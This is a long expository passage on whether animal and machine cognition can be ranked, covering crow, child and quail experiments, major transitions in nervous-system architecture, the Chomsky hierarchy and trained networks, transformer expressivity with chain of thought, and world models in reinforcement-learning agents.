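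In some trials, the block began on a ledge inside the box with a second reward attached to it. When the crow or child reached for this reward, it accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and could see what happened next. In the test trials, the block lay outside the box, and the subject had to pick it up and put it through the one hole above the platform to get the reward. Earlier rewards had come from pushing the block off the ledge, never from lifting it and putting it through a hole, so they gave the subject no reason to do this.

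None of the five crows put the block in, although each had 100 test trials and had seen the block release food 100 times. Of the 22 children, all about two years old, 16 succeeded. One succeeded before seeing how the box worked, and the researchers left that child out of the analysis. The other 15 needed about six trials on average, counting both kinds of trial.

Some of these children may have been using trial and error. Of the 14 whose successes the researchers could study in detail on video, five tried a wrong hole first. The other nine tried only the correct hole, far more than random choice among six holes would produce.

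Three more crows learned to do the whole task when the experimenters rewarded each stage of it, so the failure wasn't due to poor physical skill. Still, five birds is a small sample, and Taylor and colleagues asked for more tests. *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* (Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues, 2015) called Taylor and colleagues' conclusions premature, citing methodological and theoretical limitations.

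The dispute is partly about what counts as a causal intervention. In an earlier experiment by von Bayern and others, crows pushed down a platform with their beaks to get food, and later dropped stones onto the platform when they couldn't reach it. Taylor and colleagues don't count this as learning from observation alone, because the crows had moved the platform themselves. Taylor (2020) reviews what he calls a growing body of evidence that these crows don't reason about unobservable causal mechanisms.

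The crows do better at inventing tools. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* describes an experiment in which eight crows had pieces each too short to reach food. Four joined pieces without training, and one made tools from three and four pieces. Direct reinforcement can't explain this. The crows may have simulated the result in their heads, though the experiment doesn't show that they did. Humans start inventing tools late in childhood, so two-year-olds would probably do badly on a similar task.

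Crows also have mixed results on tasks based on Aesop's fable of the thirsty crow, in which dropping objects into a tube of water raises the level and brings food within reach. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding*, found that crows preferred sinking objects to floating ones and solid objects to hollow ones. The researchers judged the crows' understanding to rival that of children aged five to seven. But the crows failed when they had to account for a tube's width. They also failed a U-shaped task that children can solve, in which stones dropped into one tube raise the water in another that looks unconnected.

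Taylor and colleagues infer that causal understanding isn't a single general mechanism. One of the findings they cite, that crows can reason about hidden causes, is weaker support than the rest. *New Caledonian crows and hidden causal agents revisited* (O'Neill, Linder and colleagues, 2021) notes that two published commentaries had challenged it. Even without that finding, if crows are better than two-year-olds at inventing tools and worse at turning an observed cause into an action, no single order of those two abilities fits both species.

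### Papineau's failed dividing lines

Even if the abilities branch, there might be one clear step between humans and all other animals. Papineau looks for this step in *Human Minds* and says he failed to find it. He proposes three limits on means-ends reasoning in animals, but for each one he finds an animal that exceeds it.

He begins with the idea that an animal can use an action to pursue a goal only if that action has achieved the goal in the same circumstance before, for the animal or its ancestors. Pavlov's dogs refute this. A hungry dog that has learned to link a bell with food will go to the feeding place when it hears the bell, even though approaching in response to a bell has never brought it or its ancestors anything. In effect, the dog combines "bells are followed by food" with "approaching food leads to eating". Nearly all animals can be classically conditioned, so this test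 can't separate humans from other animals.

Papineau then considers a weaker claim, that animals can perhaps carry an action over to new circumstances, but only if it has led to the same goal before. The thirsty rats described earlier, which pulled a chain for sugar solution, are a counterexample.

But the rats had pulled the chain and drunk the solution themselves. Papineau finally suggests that other animals can't learn what an action leads to just by watching. He illustrates this with a second-hand anecdote, which he doesn't offer as evidence, about monkeys in Puerto Rico whose trainers sometimes put coconuts in a fire to burst them. The monkeys ate the flesh but didn't put coconuts in the fire themselves. Classical conditioning could make a monkey expect food when it saw a coconut go into the fire, but it couldn't make the monkey put one there. Nor could the food reinforce an action the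 monkey hadn't performed.

Japanese quail seem to get past this limit. Akins and Zentall let quail watch a trained bird either peck at a treadle or step on it. The watching birds copied the action only if they had also seen the trained bird get food for it, so they weren't just mimicking a movement. Dorrance and Zentall later found that the watching birds also had to be hungry while they watched. Being hungry only later, when they could copy the action, wasn't enough.

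Papineau suggests that a hungry quail may get some vicarious satisfaction from seeing another bird eat, which reinforces its tendency to copy. But hungry birds may simply pay more attention to feeding. The sight of another quail eating may also have become rewarding in itself, since quail often feed together.

Papineau offers no replacement for his three lines, but he still considers learning from observation a crucial step. He thinks advanced reasoning developed through additions to older systems, and that each addition allowed some new inferences but not others.

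The quail results are compatible with a narrower version of Papineau's last line. A person who saw a coconut fall into a fire by chance and burst could infer how to open the next one. The quail had another bird to copy, but the crows in the box experiment had only a falling block to learn from, and they failed. Papineau's counterexamples don't establish a fixed order of their own either, because the quail experiments don't show whether quail would pass the test that the rats passed.

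### Degree or kind?

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, rejects the search for a line where true cognition begins. He argues that parents without "true cognition" never had offspring that suddenly had it. He also argues that engineers can build any mixture between a person whose brain controls an assistive device and a robot with a few cultured human brain cells. He holds that no percentage of living cells in these mixtures marks the point where real cognition begins.

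He proposes an "axis of persuadability" instead of a line. It places systems by the most efficient way to change their behaviour. A mechanical clock needs physical rewiring, while a thermostat needs only a new set point. Rewards and punishments work on many animals, and humans can also respond to rational argument.

On this view, experiments decide where a system belongs. Treating a pigeon as a learner is useful because people can train pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about the birds' neurons. Treating a thermos flask as if it knew whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't improve on basic thermodynamics. Surprisingly, models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, show associative learning, which suggests that doctors might one day "train" such a network with timed doses of a drug.

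Levin's continuum has recognisable grades, each with its own method of control, but he denies that it is a *scala naturae*, a single ladder from lower to higher beings. He uses the degree of a system's cognition as shorthand for the shape and size of its capacities in a space with many dimensions. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) defends the same general approach, stressing that it is testable and helps researchers discover new capabilities.

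Levin answers critics who say that only evolved organisms really care about their goals and that software merely behaves as if it did. He asks whether fish, single cells or mitochondria really care, and notes that there is no agreed way to decide. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a sharp line between the two, but it doesn't show that abilities change gradually. Abilities could jump even if bodies change smoothly, just as water heated one degree at a time starts to boil at a particular temperature.

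In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept a profound biological continuity between humans and other animals, but argue that it hides an equally profound discontinuity between their minds. Levin's later evolutionary argument doesn't refute this position.

They put the break at higher-order relational reasoning, which includes reasoning about relations between relations. For example, two red squares look nothing like two blue circles, but the items in each pair are the same as each other. Matching the pairs on this basis requires comparing the relation within one pair with the relation within the other. The bees' choice of the larger shape doesn't show whether they can reason this way, because "larger than" is a relation between objects.

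Penn and colleagues argue in *Darwin's mistake* that there is a significant discontinuity in the degree to which humans and other animals can approximate a *physical symbol system*, which stores symbols and combines them by general rules. So even this defence of a difference in kind allows that animals may have the human ability to some degree.

*Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) reports that the published commentaries were mostly hostile and that several cited flexible relational abilities in dolphins and birds. One reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives and calls it premature to reduce the difference to one trait. It accepts that a gap exists among living species but denies that minds in between are impossible. Such a gap is good enough for sorting living animals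 but less reliable for classifying machines, since someone could build one that falls inside it.

Other replies point to upbringing and culture. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the experiences that lead to it in humans, although nobody yet knows what those experiences are. Lupyan's *Taking symbols for granted?* asks whether the discontinuity comes from external symbol systems. If it does, a human who grew up without such symbols might not show the full human ability, and the discontinuity would partly reflect access to symbols.

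### Blurred boundaries and branching orders

A ranking can be usable even when the boundaries between its grades are blurry, because the order of the grades can still be clear. For example, it may be unclear whether a nematode that avoids a harmful food is showing instrumental learning, but a rat that presses a lever for food clearly is. Assessors will disagree about some borderline cases, which they can handle by tightening the definitions or giving a range.

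If the order branches, defining the grades more precisely won't produce a single ranking. Suppose everyone agreed that crows can invent tools but can't turn an observed cause into an action, and that two-year-olds can do the second but not the first. Ranking one above the other overall would still require deciding how much each ability should count, and that can't be determined from the observations.

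Systems can still be put in a *partial order*, in which one ranks above another if it has all of the other's abilities and at least one more. Bees rank above nematodes on the abilities reported so far, because both can learn by classical conditioning and bees can also learn from reward, use maps and apply abstract relations. If two systems each have an ability the other lacks, neither ranks above the other.

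For animals, one could therefore keep a ranking up to instrumental learning and list the further abilities separately. Even that ranking may not apply to machines. The older chess engine described earlier tests moves internally but has never learned from reward. It doesn't fit anywhere on Godfrey-Smith's diagram, because every route there to testing actions internally goes through trial and error.

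## Can a change of architecture create a new level?

One can classify systems by their architecture, the way information flows through them, instead of ranking their abilities. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) do this for nervous systems in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, and argue that a few changes of architecture made possible abilities that earlier architectures could not support.

### Major transitions in cognition

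John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used the term "major transition" for events that changed what could evolve afterwards, such as the origin of multicellular bodies. Several authors have since proposed major transitions in the evolution of the mind, usually new abilities such as language or trial-and-error learning. Barron and colleagues think these proposals face a dilemma. If a new ability helped the animals that first had it, ordinary natural selection explains it, and calling it a transition adds nothing. If it helped only their distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits.

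They therefore look for changes of structure. They define a major transition as a change to the nervous system that widens what descendants can evolve. Ordinary selection must be able to explain the change at the time it happens, usually because the new structure does an old job more efficiently. The change is also hard to undo, since later abilities come to depend on it. It needn't be sudden, and animals just before and just after it may be able to do much the same things. The new mechanism may bring no jump in performance until much later.

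Barron and colleagues describe five types of architecture:

| Architecture | How information flows | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | local links between sensors and muscles, with no brain | hydra | coordinating a larger body, simple learning |
| Centralised | mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | flatworms | combining several senses |
| Recurrent | later stages feed back into earlier ones | insects | working memory, linking events separated in time |
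| Laminated | several recurrent subsystems run in parallel and interact | vertebrates, octopuses | modelling the effects of actions over several timescales |
| Reflective | the system represents its own flow of information and changes it | humans | symbolic language, new mental routines |

Recurrence shows how a small change could have large effects later. A one-way network needs ten layers to apply the same operation ten times. A recurrent network can use one layer ten times, which takes longer but needs less tissue. Saving tissue matters because the human brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy while making up 2 per cent of its mass. Once the loop exists, the network can also repeat the operation 20 times when a problem requires it, which a ten-layer one-way network can't do.

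Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Each builds on earlier ones, but the result isn't better overall. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and recurrent networks are harder to train than one-way networks.

Saberi (2025) argues in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* that a theory of this kind needs one definition that covers all its transitions and a detailed explanation of each. He thinks Barron and colleagues provide both. They acknowledge that their explanations are still speculative, because brains don't fossilise. Classifying an animal can also take some judgement. For example, the nematode's brain has some recurrent connections, but they class it as centralised because information flows mostly one way.

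### The hierarchy of automata

To make the idea of a transition exact, Klein and Barron turn to computer science in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024). An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The strings it accepts make up its *language*. The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages into four nested classes in the 1950s, and each class has a matching type of machine. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, set out the four types, which differ only in their memory:

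| Machine | Memory | Class of language | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state automaton | its current state | regular | some 0s followed by some 1s |
| Push-down automaton | also a stack, with only the top item in reach | context-free | palindromes |
| Linear bounded automaton | also a tape of limited length | context-sensitive | any word followed by itself |
| Turing machine | also an endless tape | recursively enumerable | descriptions of programs that eventually stop |

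Each machine can do everything that the ones above it in the table can do, and more. Guttman looked for this kind of cumulative order in questionnaires, but here mathematicians can prove it.

A finite-state machine cannot check whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket when brackets can be nested to any depth, because its memory is limited to a fixed number of states. For example, a machine with 100 states can be given 101 different strings containing from 0 to 100 opening brackets. At least two of these strings, say those with 30 and 70 brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If 30 closing brackets then follow, the machine will give the same verdict in both cases, although only the first string is balanced. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states.

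With only one kind of bracket, a counter would solve the problem. With both round and square brackets, the machine also has to keep track of their order, because ([]) is correct and ([)] isn't. A stack is enough for this. The machine puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At each closing bracket, it takes off the top item and checks that the two match. The string is correct if every pair matches and the stack ends up empty.

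This is a clear case of a change in architecture creating a new level, because the first machine cannot solve the problem no matter how many states it has, but can once it has a stack.

### Do trained networks show the same levels?

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tested whether real networks follow this hierarchy. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. A network that had only memorised patterns in short sequences should fail on the long ones.

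They compared a plain recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries an internal state forward, with versions that had a stack or a tape added. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, and a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The table gives the percentage of output symbols each type got right on five of the tasks, in the best of ten training runs. Guessing would score 20 per cent on bucket sort and 50 per cent on the other four.

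| Task | Plain recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? (regular) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Bucket sort (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |
| Binary multiplication (context-sensitive) | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |

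On the first three tasks, the plain, stack and tape networks perform as the theory predicts. Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the networks and found that, when a stack network did arithmetic with brackets, it stored its running result on the stack at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one. This is good evidence that the network had learned the right method. Even large amounts of extra training data didn't help some of the weaker architectures on the harder tasks.

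The results in the last two columns don't follow the hierarchy's order. The LSTM and the transformer did well on bucket sort, a context-sensitive task that requires only counting how often each symbol occurs, but neither could reverse a string, which is a context-free task. The transformer even failed the regular task in the first row. So the hierarchy, which orders the idealised machines perfectly, is an incomplete guide to ranking trained networks.

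Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, ran a test closer to the evolutionary theory. The team included Barron, Halina and Klein, who proposed that theory in 2023. The researchers created grammars at seven levels of complexity and generated 500 grammatical and 500 ungrammatical strings at a time, each 12 letters long. They trained networks on most of the strings to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical ones, then had them classify the rest.

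The team compared three types of network. Feed-forward networks took in all 12 letters at once and passed information in one direction. Plain recurrent networks moved along the string, taking in between one and 12 letters at a time. Gated recurrent networks did the same but had gates that control how much of the past state to keep, which makes training more stable. The networks had 32 to 512 neurons in up to three layers. Some were laminated, here meaning that their hidden layers were split into separate channels that joined only at the end.

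The table shows the estimated percentage of strings each type classified correctly, statistically adjusted for size and other differences. The last column gives the effect of lamination in percentage points.

| Grammar | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent | Lamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only some short sequences may occur | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 | −0.09 |
| Some short sequences must occur | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 | +0.15 |
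| They must occur fewer than a set number of times | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 | −0.16 |
| They must also occur in a set order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 | −0.10 |
| The number of repeats must be a multiple of 2 or 3 | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 | −0.48 |
| Context-free | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 | −0.36 |
| Context-sensitive | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 | −0.54 |

The gated networks beat the feed-forward ones on every grammar, and by most on the three hardest. On the context-sensitive grammars they made about half as many errors (3.5 per cent against 7.2). The plain recurrent networks did worse than the feed-forward ones on most grammars. (The paper is inconsistent about the last row, where the text reports a significant disadvantage but the percentages show a small lead.)

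Voudouris and colleagues blame unstable training. They compare it to the barrier in a major transition, which makes it hard to move from one architecture to another. A lineage that first acquired plain recurrence might have the drawbacks before it got the benefit. This is only an analogy, because the experiment trained each network by adjusting its weights and didn't simulate evolution.

Lamination made performance worse on the three hardest grammars, by a small but statistically significant amount. Across all the grammars, it lowered the plain recurrent networks' scores by 0.86 points and raised the feed-forward networks' scores by only 0.08. The team suggests that the benefits may appear in other tasks, such as learning long sequences of actions, or may require some way to coordinate the channels. That may be right, but so far the experiment supports one of the five proposed transitions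 and does not support another.

Even for recurrence, the results look more like a gradual advantage than a new level. Feed-forward networks classified nearly 93 per cent of the context-sensitive strings correctly, although they have no loops. All three network types did worst on the fifth grammar, which is regular and therefore formally simpler than the two grammars below it.

The fixed length of 12 letters probably helps explain both results. In some of the context-free grammars, for example, the first letter determined which letters could come seventh, the second which could come eighth, and so on. A network that saw seven letters at a time could check each pair directly, without a stack. Voudouris and colleagues point out this shortcut, and suspect that 12 letters were too few for the networks to recognise the repeats in the fifth grammar.

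The clearest difference in kind is the length of input the networks can process. These feed-forward networks had exactly 12 slots for letters, so they couldn't process a thirteenth, whereas a recurrent network can process longer strings. When the recurrent networks received the whole string at once, they had no advantage.

It's also unclear whether the automata hierarchy ranks minds. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) cites experiments in which people learned artificial grammars equally well regardless of the grammars' level in the hierarchy. An organism also doesn't need a brain to rank high in it. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* finds that modeling the Venus flytrap, which can count a little, takes a more complex automaton than modeling the sundew. It stresses that this isn't enough to show that the plant thinks.

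### What transformers can compute

A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from other positions, and all the positions update in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, argue that this makes transformers easier to compare with circuits than with Chomsky's machines, which work through a string one symbol at a time. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. A circuit that matches a transformer needs more gates for a longer input, but its depth stays the same.

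Fixed depth is a problem for tasks that seem to need one step after another. For example, if someone hides a ball under one of five cups and repeatedly swaps the cups, a finite-state machine can follow the ball with five states, one for each cup. A transformer that answers immediately has to work out the result in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that no such transformer can simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of unlimited length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

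Language models don't have to answer immediately. They can write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and read them back as part of their input. In the cup game, a model could write down where the ball is after each swap, and would then only need to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of $n$ tokens:

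| Intermediate steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | at most slightly more, with no known example of a gain |
| About $n$ | all regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second row means roughly ten steps and the third row roughly a thousand. The last row covers a very large class of problems, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical.

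These rows are only landmarks on a much longer scale. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ intermediate steps, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer with $n$ steps can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in roughly $n^2$ steps, while a transformer with $n^3$ steps can solve everything a Turing machine can solve in $n^3$ steps. By a classical theorem, some problems need more than $n^2$ Turing machine steps but not more than $n^3$, so the longer chain of thought can solve strictly more problems. The same reasoning puts $n^7$ steps above $n^3$, and repeating it gives infinitely many levels.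 A transformer moves up through them by taking more steps, with no change to its layers.

A transformer's place on this scale therefore depends on how people run it. In the main experiments by Delétang and colleagues, the transformers could not take their own output as input, so their poor scores don't measure what transformers can do with intermediate steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models use such steps.

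The proofs use idealised transformers. For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume simplified attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers, and they let the precision of the numbers grow slowly with the length of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that small choices like these can change the results considerably. However, the benefit of intermediate steps doesn't depend on growing precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and others found that a chain of thought lets a finite-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

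### Finite memory and imperfect training

Every physical machine has finite memory, so strictly speaking every computer and every brain is a finite-state automaton, and the formal hierarchy seems to collapse into its lowest level.

Finite-state machines can check brackets up to any fixed depth. With two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 20, a machine needs one state for each possible content of the stack and one more for "already wrong". That makes 2,097,152 states, and each extra layer of brackets roughly doubles the number. A network with 21 on-off neurons also has 2,097,152 states, so the stack doesn't necessarily save much hardware. Its advantage is that one simple rule (compare the closing bracket with the top item and remove it) works at every depth, so a network can learn the rule on short strings and apply it to long ones. Without a stack, training would have to get a very large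 number of separate transitions right, including many that never come up in short examples.

The difference between the two machines is therefore still real, but a test reveals it only if the inputs are long enough. Delétang and colleagues found that some networks that failed on longer sequences could fit their training data perfectly. A test that stopped at 40 symbols could have missed the difference.

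Even a network with the right method may get gradually worse as inputs get longer. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy decline slightly with length on some tasks they counted as solved, because small numerical errors build up. If a network gets each step right with probability 0.999, it will complete 40 steps without an error 96 per cent of the time, but 500 steps only 61 per cent of the time. Accuracy can therefore decline gradually even when networks differ sharply in method, and researchers may have to look inside a network to tell which method it uses, as Delétang and colleagues did with the stack.

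Training may also fail to find solutions that an architecture can compute in principle. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and precision, but the plain recurrent networks that Delétang and colleagues trained did not learn tasks beyond the regular level. *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a blog post about a different set of tests, reports that every architecture tested failed to generalise systematically even on regular grammars.

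Proofs of what an architecture can't do are more useful for classifying trained systems than proofs of what it can do. If no setting of the weights solves a problem, no amount of training will help, but training may also fail to find a setting that does exist.

On the odd-or-even task, a failure of training can easily be mistaken for a limit of the architecture. The transformers scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, yet the task is in TC⁰. For each number $k$, a circuit can use one majority gate, with some constant inputs added, to test whether at least $k$ of the symbols are 1s. A few more layers can then check whether the total is exactly 1, or exactly 3, and so on, however long the string is. The TC⁰ limit therefore doesn't explain why the transformers failed. Delétang and colleagues suspect they failed because, in longer sequences, the numerical codes that mark each symbol's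 position take values the network never saw in training.

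## Does means-ends reasoning require a model of the world?

Choosing an action for its consequences seems to require some way of predicting them. In reinforcement learning, a *world model* is an internal representation that predicts what would follow from different actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that in computer vision, for example, the phrase often means a program that generates video. A small maze shows what a program that learns from reward can't do without a world model.

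### Three learners in a maze

The maze starts with two doors. The left door leads to room L and then to room X, which holds 10 food pellets. The right door leads to room R and then to room Y, which holds 5. Food is worth less the longer it takes to reach, so each step multiplies its value by 0.9. Both food rooms are two steps away, which makes the left door worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and the right door worth 4.05.

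A *model-free* learner stores how good each choice is but not where it leads. After each step, it moves the value of its last choice part of the way (in this example, halfway) towards 0.9 times the value of the room it has reached. The first run to the left raises the value of L from 0 to 4.5, because the food comes next. The left door's value stays at 0, because L's value was still 0 when the learner reached it. The left door's value rises to about 2 on the second run and about 4 on the third, and settles at 8.1 after many runs.

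A *model-based* learner stores where each door leads and how much food each room holds, and works out the value of each door when it has to choose.

Suppose an experimenter cuts the food in X to 2 pellets after training. She puts each learner in L, lets it walk into X and find the change, and takes it back to the start. The model-free learner has lowered its value for L but hasn't used the left door since, so it still values that door at 8.1 and goes left. The model-based learner combines three facts (the left door leads to L, L leads to X, and X holds 2 pellets) and values the left door at 1.62. It goes right, although the left door has always led to a better reward.

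In another test, the food in X stays at 10, but the experimenter puts the learner in L and locks the door to X. Back at the start, the model-based learner goes right because it works out that the left door no longer leads to food, while the model-free learner goes left again.

The *successor representation*, which goes back to work by Peter Dayan, falls between these two. For each place or choice, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The value of $s$ is then

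$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Here $R(s')$ is the reward in place $s'$ and $M(s,s')$ is the discounted number of expected visits to it. For the left door, the entries are 0.9 for L, 0.81 for X, and 0 for R and Y. A learner can acquire these entries by making the same kind of small corrections as a model-free learner, according to *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*.

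*Reward Bases* explains that the learner can recompute its values as soon as a reward changes, because it stores the rewards separately from the expected visits. With 2 pellets in X, the left door is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the learner goes right. But a locked door makes the 0.81 itself wrong. While in L, the learner can correct the entries for L, but the entries for the left door stay the same until it goes through that door again.

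The table shows how much each learner values the left door and which way it goes. The right door is worth 4.05 throughout.

| Learner | After training | Food in X cut to 2 | Door to X locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 8.1, left | 8.1, left | 8.1, left |
| Successor representation | 8.1, left | 1.62, right | 8.1, left |
| Model-based | 8.1, left | 1.62, right | 0, right |

The expected visits also depend on the learner's habits, so a learner with the successor representation adapts to a changed reward only in places its habits already lead to. Suppose R has another door, which leads to an empty room Z that the learner never enters. The experimenter then puts 20 pellets in Z and lets the learner find them. A model-based learner will now value the right door at 16.2. A learner with the successor representation has an entry of 0 for Z, so the new food adds nothing to the right door's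 value.

The three learners form a cumulative order on the two main tests, since the only one that copes with the locked door also copes with the change of food. The middle learner, which uses the successor representation, copes only with the change of food. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* explains that this representation can make behaviour sensitive to changes in the value of an outcome. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has come to dislike may therefore lack a full model of what leads to what.

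### The same test in people

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for signs of the successor representation in human choices. In a task of this kind, which *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants see two sequences of three items, each followed by a reward. Suppose A–B–C brings 10 points and D–E–F brings 1. Participants then see only the later part of each sequence, with one of two changes:

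- The rewards swap, so B–C brings 1 point and E–F brings 10.
- The last items swap and keep their rewards, so B–F brings 1 point and E–C brings 10.

Finally, participants choose between A and D. They haven't seen either since the change, but D is now the better choice in both conditions. In both, a model-free learner would still choose A and a model-based learner would switch to D. A learner with the successor representation would switch only when the rewards swap. When the last items swap, it still predicts that A leads to C, and C is still worth 10.

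Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty when the transitions change, and called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Researchers had traditionally treated both conditions as tests of model-based learning. If people simply mixed model-free habits with model-based planning, they should do equally well in both conditions, whatever the mixture. Their particular difficulty with changed transitions therefore suggests that some human choices rely on something like the successor representation.

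People can plan, even if they have difficulty doing it. The result is better evidence that a person can be at different grades for different choices, as can a rat that presses a lever from habit after long training.

### What an agent's choices reveal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently if they just keep sensing and acting. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that this view is wrong for agents that can pursue many different goals.

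The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals (go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher) or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

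The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues show how to extract a world model from such an agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time, and the door always closes again. An observer who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to push ten times and get either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. The robot's first action commits it to one of these two results.

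When $r$ is 6, "more than six" has a 65 per cent chance of being right, so an optimal robot chooses it. When $r$ is 7, "at most seven" has a 62 per cent chance, so the robot switches. The observer can infer from the switch that the push works about seven times in ten. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failures also limits the size of this error.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of what each action does throughout the world. If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, then

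$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with an even chance, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | $\delta$ = 0.1 | $\delta$ = 0.5 | $\delta$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Greater competence and deeper goals require a more accurate model. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success must contain a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The model can still be inaccurate for rare events. With a depth of 101 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the error for an outcome with a probability of 0.001 can be almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that outcome.

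The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals are all one step away, because they only need to know which action is most likely to work. If one button opens a door 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time, an optimal agent presses the first. It would do the same if the first worked only 30 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent do not narrow the range of possible values for any single probability.

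The model-free learner in the maze falls outside the theorem for a different reason. It has learned only to get food, and it would have to be retrained to go to room R and back. The theorem does apply to a model-free system if its training has made it good at enough different goals.

### How sharp is the boundary?

The theorem guarantees very little for goals just deeper than one step, so the difference between one-step goals and deeper ones is less sharp than it looks. If an outcome has an even chance, an estimate of its probability can't be off by more than 0.5. At depth two, the error bound is 0.71 even for a perfect agent, so it rules nothing out. The bound first becomes informative at depth four and then improves gradually. The theorem therefore gives no particular point at which an agent acquires a world model.

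Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find that even agents with only one goal have partial knowledge of their environment. They consider the class of goals in the earlier theorem unnatural, and instead study agents that maximise a single reward. If all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, an observer who learns the best policy gains exactly $N \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, where $N$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or 2.3 bits per state. Describing the environment exactly would take infinitely many bits, because its probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

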